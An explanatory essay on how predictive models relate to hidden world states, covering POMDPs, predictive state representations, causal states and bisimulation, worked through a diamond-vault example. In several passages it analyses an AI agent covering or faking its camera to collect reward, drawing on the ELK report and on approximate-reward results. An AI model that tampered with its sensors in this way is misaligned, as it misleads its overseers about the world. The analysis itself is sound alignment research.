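# Does a Predictive Model Represent the World or Its Own Observations?

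## What separates a model of the world from a model of its sensors?

A predictive model, in machine learning, is a program that learns from past sensor readings to give probabilities for later ones. For example, a camera might watch a diamond in a vault and send its pictures to a model that receives nothing else. Even if the model gives every picture exactly the right probability, it may have nothing inside it that tracks the diamond, because a photograph of the diamond placed in front of the lens would produce much the same pictures. The example is adapted from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an AI-run vault that might satisfy its owners by fooling the camera.

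Engineers often call a predictor with an internal state a "world model", but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some researchers use the term for a tool for understanding, which compresses sensor data into a representation of the things and mechanisms that produce the data. Others use it for a tool for prediction, which they judge by the futures it generates. The team points out that a video generator can produce very realistic futures and still lose track of hidden state. For example, it might lose track of an object that has gone behind a door.

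### Hidden states, observations and beliefs

The usual mathematical setting for the problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain it with a robot that must find its way around an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A POMDP has six parts:

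- a set of hidden states (or latent states), the possible conditions of the world at a moment, which the robot does not see directly;
- a set of actions;
- a set of observations, the possible sensor readings;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of reading o when action a has led to state s′;
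- a reward function, which scores actions in states and matters for planning more than for prediction.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A robot that acts only on its latest sensor reading will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Kaelbling and colleagues instead give the robot a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history of its actions and observations. The most likely state alone would not be enough, because it doesn't show how uncertain the robot is, and a lost robot may do best to stop and read a sign. A correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic for the history, which means that no further detail of the past would add information about the present state.

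After action a and observation o, the new belief b′ in each state s′ follows from the old belief b:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum in brackets updates the old belief to account for how the world may have changed since. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states in which the reading was likely. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the reading, makes the new beliefs add up to one. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) writes the same rule with matrices. It multiplies the belief, a row of numbers, by a transition matrix and then by a diagonal matrix of reading probabilities, and rescales the result. The paper calls the states "hidden or nominal" and develops a rival approach that builds state from predictions of observations alone.

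Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a robot in a row of four squares, where only the third, the goal, looks different. Moves east or west succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way, and a robot that meets a wall stays put. The robot starts with equal belief in the three ordinary squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs in squares one, two and four are 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After it moves east again and gets the same reading, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The belief shifted sharply towards square four even though the two readings were identical, so a belief state is more than a record of what the sensor shows.

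### The diamond and the cover

The vault also needs four hidden states, because the diamond is either in or out and the camera is either uncovered or covered by a fake picture. The prior is 0.7 for "in, uncovered" and 0.1 for each of the other three states. At each step, if the diamond is still inside, a thief takes it with probability 0.2, and then the model gets its reading. A stolen diamond does not come back. An uncovered camera shows a diamond with probability 0.9 if the diamond is in and 0.1 if it is out. A covered camera shows a diamond with probability 0.9 whether the diamond is in or out.

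The example has two actions. "Look" leaves the camera as it is, and "cover" puts the fake picture in front of the lens before the reading and leaves it there. A variant adds a third action, "weigh", which returns a scale reading instead of a picture. The scale reads heavy exactly when the diamond is in.

Suppose the action is "look" and the camera shows a diamond. The update runs as follows.

| Hidden state | Old belief | After possible theft | Chance of a diamond picture | Product | New belief |
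|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In, uncovered | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.504 | 0.712 |
| In, covered | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.102 |
| Out, uncovered | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| Out, covered | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.153 |

The risk of theft moves a fifth of the belief in each "in" state to the matching "out" state, which lowers the belief that the diamond is in from 0.80 to 0.64. The products add up to 0.708, the probability the model should have given to a diamond picture beforehand. Dividing each product by 0.708 gives the last column. The picture is evidence that the diamond is in, and raises that belief to about 0.81. It is also weaker evidence that the camera is covered, and raises that belief from 0.20 to about 0.25.

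If the action is "cover" instead of "look", the belief after possible theft is 0.64 for "in, covered" and 0.36 for "out, covered". The camera shows a diamond with probability 0.9 in both states, so the picture doesn't change the belief. On later steps the correct probability that the diamond is in falls to 0.51 and then 0.41, while the correct forecast for the next picture stays at 0.9. A model could therefore stop tracking the diamond, remember only that the camera is covered, and keep forecasting 0.9. Its predictions are perfect as long as "look" and "cover" are the only actions. If "weigh" is also available, the correct probability of "heavy" on the step after covering is 0.51, and a model that has stopped tracking the diamond lacks the information to compute it.

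What a system can learn from its sensor readings thus depends on which actions it can take. Taylor et al. (2016) make the same point with a sandwich in front of a camera and on a scale. A rock of the right weight and a printed picture of a sandwich would give the same immediate readings as the real food, but moving the camera would reveal that the Picture is only paper. A "delusion box", a simulation that feeds the system false readings whatever it does next, is harder to detect. If the simulation is good enough, no later action lets the system distinguish it from the real sandwich. Extra sensors and actions therefore make the readings harder to fake, but they don't guarantee that the system can detect every fake.

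### Sensors as part of the world

A predictor can model both the world and its sensors, because the sensors are part of the world. The camera, for example, is an object in the vault, and whether something covers it is half of the hidden state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* says a world model should contain "observation formation", or how the world gives rise to readings, along with hidden state and the effects of actions.

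A model that omits the sensors also gets the rest of the world wrong. For example, a model of the vault with only two states, "in" and "out", treats every picture as coming from an uncovered camera. It starts with a belief of 0.80 that the diamond is in. After one "cover" and a diamond picture, its belief is 0.94, but the correct figure is 0.64. After a "look" and a second diamond picture, its belief is 0.96, but the correct figure is 0.51. Kaelbling and colleagues discuss a related worry, that an agent planning with belief states seems to earn reward merely for believing that things are going well. They reply that the beliefs match the true probabilities because the agent computes them from a correct model of observations and transitions. The two-state model is incorrect, so an agent that planned with it would expect the same results from "cover" as from "look". After covering the camera,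 it would take each diamond picture as good evidence that the diamond was safe.

Training on pictures would discourage this mistake. After "cover", the two-state model gives a diamond picture a probability of 0.61, but the true frequency is 0.9, so a learner would predict better if it represented the cover. With only "look" and "cover" available, representing what is behind the cover would not improve its predictions. A predictor that learns from its sensors may therefore model them well but fail to model the world beyond them.

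In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider a more general version of the problem, in which the agent is a physical part of the world it models. They describe a proposal that separates what the agent can learn by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. The observation function in a POMDP similarly links each hidden state to the data. Demski and Garrabrant are unsure that this is the right structure, and remark that it is not how they imagine babies learning. The vault example supplies the bridge, but a trained model has to learn one and need not store it separately from its model of the world.

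### Three questions in one

The question of whether a model represents the world includes at least three narrower questions: what information its internal state carries, whether that state changes as the world does, and whether anyone can tell which part of it stands for what. A model can meet one of these criteria without meeting another.

Researchers disagree about how much information a model's internal state must contain. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful only if any two different states of the world produce different internal states. They assume a deterministic world and noiseless sensors. In the vault, the history rarely settles the hidden state, so the natural counterpart is to require that the internal state determine the belief state. Other papers set weaker standards. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling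 through Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a system for text environments whose learned state must preserve only the differences between histories that affect future observable outcomes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) does not assume that the internal state equals the physical one, and makes its adequacy depend on what someone wants to find out from it. The survey *World Models* (2026) requires whatever suffices for useful prediction and control. If "look" and "cover" are the only actions, a model that no longer represents the diamond behind the cover meets the standard of future observations but fails the stricter one, which an owner who wants to know about the diamond would prefer.

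The condition on evolution concerns change over time. Write r(s) for the internal state that corresponds to the world's state s, f for the world's true dynamics and f̂ for the dynamics the model has learned. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider require that, for every state s and action a,

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

In words, letting the world change and then encoding the result must give the same answer as encoding first and then applying the model's transition. This condition is not enough by itself, since a model whose internal state never changes satisfies it perfectly. Carrying the right information is not enough either. In a demonstration on CartPole, a standard control task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true state as the internal state and added noise to the predicted transitions. Decoders still recovered the state perfectly at each moment, but the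 predictions of later states and the task reward both got worse. In the vault, a model would have the same fault if its belief about a covered diamond were correct now but it failed to lower that belief by a fifth at the next step.

Even a model that passes on both counts may be unreadable. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the CartPole state with a reversible nonlinear function, which loses no information. A linear decoder then did poorly, and only a nonlinear one recovered everything. They could train these decoders because their simulator gave them the true states, which the owner of a vault with one camera does not have. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with a separate variable for what is at each point in space, and a human who thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A simple function turns the predictor's variables into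 the human's, but someone still has to find that function. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a test for whether a network has a world model to find. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner receives camera images of a living room, and the network has a world model if its computation passes through a simplified state of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan.

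Philosophers have long argued over a version of this question, which they call the problem of distal content. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson asks why a mental state is about a snake when a snake-shaped impression on the retina causes it just as reliably. Fred Dretske held that if a creature has only one way of detecting a thing, it is undetermined whether its state is about the thing or the signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his example of a sea bacterium whose internal magnets steer it towards water without oxygen. The magnets can equally well be said to indicate the lack of oxygen or the direction of the local magnetic field. A second, independent route helps, because a state that either sight or sound can trigger is not about the sight or the sound in particular. The scale adds roughly this to the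 camera. A sceptic can still reply that the state is about "a diamond picture or a heavy reading". Dretske answered that a creature able to keep learning new signs of the same thing has no fixed list of such readings. Barry Loewer objected that the list becomes fixed at death, when learning ends. A predictor that has finished training seems to have a fixed list too.

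## Can state be defined by predictions of observations alone?

Computing a belief state requires a list of the hidden states. The vault example came with a list of four, but a learner that receives only sensor readings has no such list. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposes a kind of state that doesn't need one. This predictive state is a list of probabilities of future observations from which every other prediction about the system follows. The idea extends Jaeger's observable operator models (*Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, 2000), which mostly concern systems that produce observations without receiving actions.

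The basic unit is the test, a sequence of actions together with the observations that might follow them. In the vault, "look and see a diamond, then look and see a diamond again" is a test. Its probability is the chance of those readings if someone takes those actions, even if no one ever does. Littman and colleagues write that if we knew the outcomes of all possible tests, we would know "everything there is to know about the system". That is true by definition if the system is a source of readings, but less obvious if it is a vault with a diamond in it.

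The main example in "Predictive Representations of State" has five squares in a row and a hidden marker. The action "float" moves the marker one square left or right at random, leaving it in place if it would go past an end, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that a reset gives 1 if the marker was already at the right-hand end. The chance that a reset gives 1 is 1 just after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. A model that remembers only a fixed number of recent actions and observations can't always predict this correctly, because the last reset may be further back than its memory. A POMDP can, by tracking the probability that the marker is on each square. A predictive state needs only two numbers, which are the chance of a 1 from resetting now and the chance of a 1 from resetting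 after one more float. Together they determine all later predictions, because they identify how far the chance has fallen since the last reset.

### The system-dynamics matrix

Singh and colleagues derive predictive states from an infinite table, the system-dynamics matrix. It has a row for every history, starting with the empty one, and a column for every test. The entry for history h and test t is the probability of t after h:

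p(t | h) = p(ht) ÷ p(h)

Here ht is the history followed by the test. Both numbers on the right are probabilities of sequences that begin at the start of time, so the first row of the matrix determines all the others. Part of the matrix for the vault looks like this:

| History so far | Look: diamond | Look twice: two diamonds | Cover: diamond | Weigh: heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.708 | 0.537 | 0.9 | 0.640 |
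| Look, diamond | 0.759 | 0.587 | 0.9 | 0.651 |
| Cover, diamond | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.512 |
| Cover, diamond, cover, diamond | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.410 |

If the vault has no scale, the last column does not exist, and the last two rows agree on every test.

Singh and colleagues treat this matrix as the system itself, not a model of it. They define the system's linear dimension as the rank of the matrix, which is the largest number of columns such that none is a weighted sum of the others. Even an infinite matrix can have a small rank, in which case all its columns are weighted sums of a few of them.

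### Core tests and the state update

Suppose the rank is k. Any k independent columns will serve as a basis, and the tests that head them are the core tests. The predictive state after history h is the row of their k probabilities, written p(Q | h). Every other test t has a column of weights mₜ, the same for all histories, such that

p(t | h) = p(Q | h) · mₜ

To update the state after action a and observation o, the model needs the new probability of each core test q. By the definition of conditional probability,

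p(q | hao) = p(aoq | h) ÷ p(ao | h) = [ p(Q | h) · m₍aoq₎ ] ÷ [ p(Q | h) · m₍ao₎ ]

The second step works because "do a, see o, then run q" and "do a, see o" are both tests, so both have weights. As in the belief update, the model multiplies its state by fixed numbers and rescales, but the formula contains no hidden state.

In the vault without a scale, three core tests are enough: one look that shows a diamond, two looks that both show a diamond, and one look that shows no diamond. At the start their probabilities are 0.708, 0.537 and 0.292. After a look that shows a diamond, the new chance of a diamond is 0.537 ÷ 0.708, or 0.759. The new chance of two diamonds requires the old chance of three, which for every history is

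p(three) = 1.72 p(two) − 0.81 p(one) + 0.0648

This gives 0.416, and dividing by 0.708 gives 0.587. The predictions for the first and third core tests always add up to one, so the constant 0.0648 can be written as 0.0648 times their sum. The negative weight −0.81 could not appear in the matrices of a POMDP, where every entry is a probability or a product of probabilities.

Littman and colleagues also give a procedure for finding core tests from a POMDP. For each test it considers, the procedure lists the test's probability from each hidden state, and keeps the test if this list is not a weighted sum of the lists for tests already kept. It then adds an action and observation to the front of each kept test, and stops when none of these longer tests meets the same criterion. With k hidden states, the procedure keeps at most k tests, none longer than k steps.

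### Why k hidden states give a dimension of at most k

A POMDP with k hidden states always produces a system-dynamics matrix of rank k or less. To see why, write p(t | s) for the probability of test t if the world is certainly in hidden state s, and b(s) for the belief in s after history h. Whatever happened in the past can affect the future only through the present hidden state, so

p(t | h) = Σₛ b(s) p(t | s)

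This is a matrix product. Let B be the matrix whose rows are the belief states, one row for each history and one column for each hidden state. Let U be the matrix of test probabilities p(t | s), with one row for each hidden state and one column for each test. The system-dynamics matrix D is then

D = B U

B has k columns and U has k rows, so each has rank at most k. Their product also has rank at most k, because a product never has a higher rank than either factor. A linear predictive state therefore never needs more numbers than the belief state of the smallest POMDP for the same system.

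The linear dimension still doesn't measure how many things are in the world, or even the size of the smallest possible memory. The five-square system has linear dimension 5, but two predictions are enough if the update can be nonlinear. Singh and colleagues cite a more extreme case, a ring of k bits where only the leftmost is visible. The actions rotate the ring either way or flip the visible bit. A linear predictive state needs 2ᵏ core tests for this system, but a nonlinear one needs only k + 1.

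### A process that no finite set of hidden states can produce

The converse of the theorem is false, since a process can have linear dimension 3 even though no finite POMDP generates it. Jaeger shows this for hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs with only one action. A hidden Markov model has one matrix for each observation. To get the probability of a sequence, one multiplies a starting vector by the matrices for the sequence's observations, in order, and adds up the entries of the result. An observable operator model uses the same rule but allows negative numbers in the matrices and vectors, as long as no sequence gets a negative probability.

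Jaeger's example, the "probability clock", produces a stream of the letters a and b. Its state is a vector of three numbers that starts at (0.75, 0, 0.25). Each a turns the vector by one radian around the first axis and halves its length, and each b returns it to the starting direction. If n letters a have appeared since the last b, the probability that the next letter is an a is

½ × S(n + 1) ÷ S(n), where S(n) = 0.75 + 0.25 (sin n + cos n)

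For n from 0 to 6, this gives 0.55, 0.40, 0.31, 0.37, 0.73, 0.79 and 0.60. As long as no b appears, the probability keeps rising and falling about once every six steps, and it never exactly repeats.

No finite hidden Markov model can do this, for a geometric reason. In a model with n hidden states, every belief is a mixture of the n beliefs that are each certain of one hidden state. In terms of the clock's three numbers, the possible states would therefore fill a cone with at most n edges, and a slice through the cone would be a polygon. Each letter a turns this polygon by one radian, and the turned polygon must fit inside the original. Since the two have the same area, they must coincide, with corners landing on corners. After some finite number of turns, every corner would then be back where it began. That can't happen, because no whole number of one-radian turns makes a whole number of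 full circles. A circle does fit into itself after any turn, and a round cone keeps the clock's probabilities valid.

Negative numbers matter here because a rotation matrix contains them. *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2019) explains the effect through eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. With negative entries allowed, the largest eigenvalue can be a complex number, and the state can then oscillate. Jaeger also rewrites the clock so that its three numbers are probabilities of the next two letters. Even then, the matrix for the letter *a* contains entries of −0.395 and −0.125.

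The clock can be described with hidden states if infinitely many are allowed, one for each possible number of letters since the last b. The example shows that a short predictive state need not correspond to a short list of conditions the world can be in. Jaeger points out that a finite hidden Markov model exists if the angle is a rational fraction of a circle, but it needs at least as many states as the number of turns it takes to return to the starting point. Some choices of angle make that number as large as one likes while the dimension stays at 3.

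This generality makes it harder to check that a model is valid. It is easy to check that a list of non-negative numbers adds up to one, but there is no known general way to check that a model with negative weights never produces a negative probability. *Quantum Tensor Networks, Stochastic Processes, and Weighted Automata* (2020) describes the problem as undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case. The clock itself had this problem. In *An improved probability clock* (2012), Jaeger reports that its original starting vector works for an angle of one radian but gives negative "probabilities" for some other angles, an error that went unnoticed for years. Starting from (0.9, 0, 0.1) works for every angle.

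An advantage of such models is that a learner can estimate them by counting. Jaeger counts how often certain short sequences follow others, directly and with a given letter in between, and computes the letter's matrix from the two sets of counts. He demonstrates the method on a string of only 20 letters, and two of the eight numbers it yields are negative. Littman and colleagues hoped for something similar in systems with actions, where methods for learning POMDPs tend to get stuck in poor solutions. They noted that counting is harder there because the frequencies also depend on the learner's actions.

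### When predictions determine beliefs

The factorization D = B U also shows when a predictive state contains the whole belief state. Each core test's probability is a weighted sum of its probabilities from the hidden states, with the beliefs as weights. Someone who knows U and the predictive state can therefore try to solve for the beliefs. The solution is guaranteed to be unique if U has full row rank, which means that no hidden state's probabilities, across all the available tests, equal a weighted sum of the other states' probabilities.

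For the vault, the relevant part of U is as follows.

| Hidden state | One look: diamond | Two looks: two diamonds | Weigh: heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In, uncovered | 0.74 | 0.535 | 0.8 |
| Out, uncovered | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| In, covered | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Out, covered | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |

The probability of 0.74 includes the chance of theft, since it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1. The probability of two diamonds in a row is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.535.

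If "look" and "cover" are the only actions, every test of any length has the same probability from both covered states. The rank of U and the linear dimension are both 3. After a look that showed a diamond, the predictive state's values of 0.759 and 0.587 determine a belief of 0.712 in "in, uncovered", 0.034 in "out, uncovered" and 0.254 in the two covered states together. But any division of that 0.254 between "in" and "out" gives the same predictions.

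With the scale, the last column separates the covered states. The rank rises to 4, and the predictive state determines all four beliefs. The belief that the diamond is in equals the chance of a heavy reading divided by 0.8. An action that removed the fake picture before the next reading would also raise the rank to 4, since the camera would then show a diamond with probability 0.74 if the diamond had been in and 0.1 if it had been out. This holds even if the owner never removes the picture, because the predictive state has to include a prediction of what the camera would show if the owner did, and that prediction depends on the diamond.

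Full row rank guarantees that predictions determine beliefs, but in special cases predictions can determine them without it. If the vault certainly held the diamond at first and nobody ever robbed it, the two covered rows would still be identical. But the diamond's presence would be certain after every history, so predictions would not need to reveal it. In the vault with a thief, the correct probability that the diamond is still there keeps falling while the cover is in place, but the predictive state stays the same.

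The choice of tests also matters, because different actions can distinguish different states. Jaeger extended his models to systems with actions, but when the state of such a model consists of predictions, every test in it must use the same sequence of actions. Singh and colleagues constructed a system with four hidden states that no model of this form can represent. One action does not distinguish the second state from the third, the other does not distinguish the first from the third, and the system resets before a longer sequence can help. A predictive state that includes tests of both actions can represent the system.

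### Causal states

State can be defined by predictions without the weighted sums that linear dimension depends on, by putting two histories in the same group whenever they give the same probability to every test. In computational mechanics, a branch of physics concerned with how processes store information, these groups are called the causal states of the process. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) defines them for processes without actions, and *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends the definition to processes with inputs. The definition establishes less than the word "causal" suggests. Shalizi and Crutchfield remark that causality enters their theory only in the weakest sense, that of one kind of event regularly following another.

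A simple case is a stream of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. After an even number of ones, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after an odd number it must be 1. No fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to tell whether the count so far is even or odd, because a block can be longer than that. Yet there are only two causal states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and the current state and the new symbol together determine the next state.

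Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict as well as the complete history and that no coarser grouping does. Suppose another grouping puts two histories with different distributions over futures into one group. Its forecast for that group mixes those distributions. A mixture is more uncertain than its parts are on average, so this grouping predicts worse. Any grouping that predicts as well as the complete history must therefore keep such histories separate. It may split causal states into smaller groups, but it can't merge them, except for histories that have probability zero.

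Churilov (2026), in *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics*, proves a matching result for systems with actions. If a summary of the history determines the probability of every test, it also determines which group the history belongs to. Every perfect predictor, whatever its design, must therefore keep at least enough information to identify the group. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) similarly shows that agents must distinguish in memory between histories with different predictive states to do well on certain bets about tests. Neither result rules out keeping more, so a perfect predictor may also keep information that its predictions don't need, such as the location of a covered diamond.

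Each causal state corresponds to a distinct row of the system-dynamics matrix, while the linear dimension is the number of linearly independent rows. The number of causal states can be much larger than the dimension. The five-square system has dimension 5 but infinitely many causal states, one for each possible number of floats since the last reset. In *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to approximate causal states from actions and observations. They also related causal states to bisimulation, which groups the states of the world by how they behave.

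In the vault without a scale, all histories that contain a "cover" belong to one causal state, regardless of how long ago the cover happened or how strong the evidence was that the diamond was there beforehand. Adding the scale splits that causal state into infinitely many, according to the probability that the diamond is still inside. The diamond and the thief are the same in both cases, which differ only in which experiments are possible.

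### A reward for the diamond

Littman and colleagues wanted to predict a system, not control it, so they left rewards out. Later researchers used predictive states for planning, which raises the question of whether the state contains enough information to determine the reward. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, prove that it may not. Their proof uses a world with many hidden states but only one possible observation. Every test then has probability 1 after every history, so the predictive state never changes. The hidden state can still change, and the reward with it, so no function of the predictive state, linear or nonlinear, can determine the reward.

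For linear functions, they give an exact condition. The predictive state determines an action's expected reward if and only if the list of that action's rewards, one for each hidden state, is a weighted sum of the columns of U. When U has full row rank, every list meets this condition. The predictive state can fail to determine expected reward in systems where it is shorter than the belief state, but this compactness is also what makes predictive states attractive.

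Suppose the owner of the vault wants the reward to be 1 on every step when the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise. The rewards for "in, uncovered", "out, uncovered", "in, covered" and "out, covered" are then 1, 0, 1, 0. Without a scale, every column of U has equal entries for the two covered states, and so does any weighted sum of columns. The rewards for those two states differ, so the predictive state can't determine this reward. With a scale, the list of rewards is 1.25 times the column for a heavy reading, so the predictive state can determine it.

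An approximate reward can create an incentive to cover the camera. The closest approximation, by the least-squares formula that Baisero and Amato derive, is 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5. It is correct while the camera is uncovered and gives 0.5 per step once the camera is covered, wherever the diamond is. Covering the camera has no effect on the thief, so it gains nothing under the owner's real reward. Under the approximation, an agent that believes the diamond has gone receives 0.5 per step if it covers the camera and nothing if it doesn't.

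Baisero and Amato found the same kind of distortion in a standard test problem. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, picks up a load at one end and drops it at the other. It observes whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but never whether it is carrying anything. There are ten hidden states, and the linear dimension is 5. The true reward is 1 for reaching the loading end empty or the unloading end loaded. The closest approximation gives a reward of 0.5 at either end, loaded or not, so the best policy under it is to walk to one end and stay there. Under the true reward, the policy planned with this approximation scored 0.6, while the best policy scored 4.5 and acting at random scored 1.2.

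Of 63 small POMDPs, most of them from a public collection of classic problems, 8 failed the condition. Baisero and Amato could solve 6 of the 8 in reasonable time, and in 5 of those the approximate reward led to a worse policy than the true reward did. This suggests that when the approximation fails, it tends to fail badly. The share of failures is weak evidence about larger systems, since these are textbook problems that researchers designed for other purposes.

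Some earlier work avoided the problem by treating the reward as one more observation. Baisero and Amato object that this changes the task, because an agent that sees its reward can use it to infer the hidden state. In the vault, a visible reward for the diamond would be a perfect diamond sensor. Their solution keeps the observations unchanged and adds to the state the expected reward of an action at the end of a test, so that the core predictions cover rewards as well as observations. The enlarged state reproduced the correct rewards in all 63 problems.

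For the vault without a scale, the enlargement adds a fourth number to the predictive state, the probability that the diamond is in the vault. No picture taken after "cover" can help estimate or correct that number. Someone has to specify that the reward concerns the diamond and assume that thieves are as active behind the cover as in front of it.

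## When do two states of the world count as the same?

Bisimulation groups states of the world, whereas causal states group histories that give the same predictions. Bisimulation starts from a complete list of states, such as the four in the vault, and merges any two that give the same immediate outcomes and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first appeared in 2004) traces the idea to work by Milner and Park around 1980 on computer processes that run side by side. Larsen and Skou extended it to processes with probabilities in 1991. Givan, Dean and Greig added rewards in 2003 to shrink large planning problems by merging states whose differences don't affect the plan.

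Their setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a POMDP in which the agent sees the state directly, so there is no observation function.

### Splitting classes until nothing changes

Write r(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, C) for the total probability that action a takes the world from s into some state in the set C. A way of sorting states into classes is a bisimulation if any two states s and s′ in the same class satisfy two conditions for every action a:

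- r(s, a) = r(s′, a);
- T(s, a, C) = T(s′, a, C) for every class C.

The second condition refers to the classes the definition is supposed to produce, so many sortings can satisfy it. For example, putting every state in its own class always satisfies it. Two states are bisimilar if at least one bisimulation puts them together, and grouping all bisimilar states gives the coarsest sorting that meets both conditions.

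An algorithm called partition refinement finds this sorting. It begins with all states in one class and first separates states with different rewards. It then repeatedly splits any class whose members have different probabilities of moving into some other class, until no such class remains. The algorithm never separates two bisimilar states, because they have the same reward and the same probability of entering any group of classes that it has not yet split. When it stops, the remaining classes satisfy both conditions. Each round that changes anything adds at least one class, so with n states there are at most n − 1 such rounds, as *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out for a closely related algorithm. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) adapted the method from older algorithms for simplifying automata, in a form that doesn't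 have to list every state.

### The vault under two rewards

Suppose the owner of the vault uses an agent that can see all four states, including what is behind the cover. The owner might give it a reward of 1 for every picture of a diamond, or 1 for every step that begins with the diamond in the vault. The expected rewards are as follows.

| State | Pay for the picture: look | Pay for the picture: cover | Pay for the diamond: either action |
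|---|---|---|---|
| In, uncovered | 0.74 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Out, uncovered | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| In, covered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Out, covered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the owner rewards the agent for the picture, the first round of splitting gives three classes: "in, uncovered", "out, uncovered", and the two covered states together. Both covered states lead only to covered states, so the second round changes nothing. The two covered states are therefore bisimilar. The agent can see that one contains a diamond and the other does not, but this difference never affects its reward.

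If the owner pays for the diamond, the first round gives two classes, "in" and "out". An "in" state leads to "in" with probability 0.8 and to "out" with probability 0.2, whether or not the camera is covered and whichever action the agent takes. An "out" state leads only to "out". The algorithm therefore stops with these two classes, which don't depend on the camera. If the owner pays for both, all four states have different rewards, so none of them merge. If the owner pays for neither, all four merge into one.

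Adding a scale doesn't change these results as long as weighing earns no reward, whereas with predictive states, adding "weigh" raised the linear dimension from 3 to 4. Bisimulation for MDPs depends only on rewards and on how the world moves between classes, not on what a sensor could reveal. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) describes it as a formal account of which differences between states are relevant to a task. Bisimulation alone therefore can't settle whether a model ought to represent the diamond, because the answer depends on the task, which someone has to choose first.

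### From exact equality to distance

Bisimulation requires probabilities to be exactly equal, which is a problem when they are estimates. Suppose the owner pays for the diamond, but thieves succeed with probability 0.201 when the camera starts the step covered, and 0.2 otherwise. The first round still produces "in" and "out". The second round then splits "in" by whether the camera is covered, because the diamond's chance of staying in differs between the two cases. The description therefore has to include the camera again, and it would even if the probabilities differed by only one in a billion.

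Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replace the yes-or-no question with a distance between states that is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. In the slightly simpler form that Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, use, the distance satisfies

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W(T(s, a), T(s′, a)) ]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where the distance from state u to state v is d(u, v). If the two distributions give the same total probability to each class of bisimilar states, probability only has to move within classes, where d is zero,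 so W is zero.

Since the shipping cost depends on d, the formula defines d in terms of itself. The usual way to solve it is to start with a distance of zero between all states and apply the formula repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size.

Suppose the original vault has a reward for the diamond and γ = 0.9, and let D be the distance between "in" and "out". The rewards in these two states differ by 1. After one step, a fifth of the probability that began at "in" has moved to "out", and the other four fifths would have to be moved there over a distance D. So D = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × D, which gives about 3.57. With the slightly better thieves behind the cover, the distance between "in, uncovered" and "in, covered" is only about 0.011. The exact method treats the two differences alike, but under the metric the first is about 300 times the second.

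### What the distance says about value

The value of a state, V*(s), is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onwards if the agent acts as well as possible. Ferns and colleagues prove that

|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′)

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left in a finite plan. With no steps left, all values are zero and the bound holds. Suppose it holds with n steps left. With one more step, the values of two states differ by at most the difference in immediate reward plus γ times the difference in expected later value. Moving a unit of probability from u to v changes the expected later value by at most d(u, v), so the total difference in that expectation is at most W. The two terms therefore add up to at most d. Letting n grow extends the result to endless plans.

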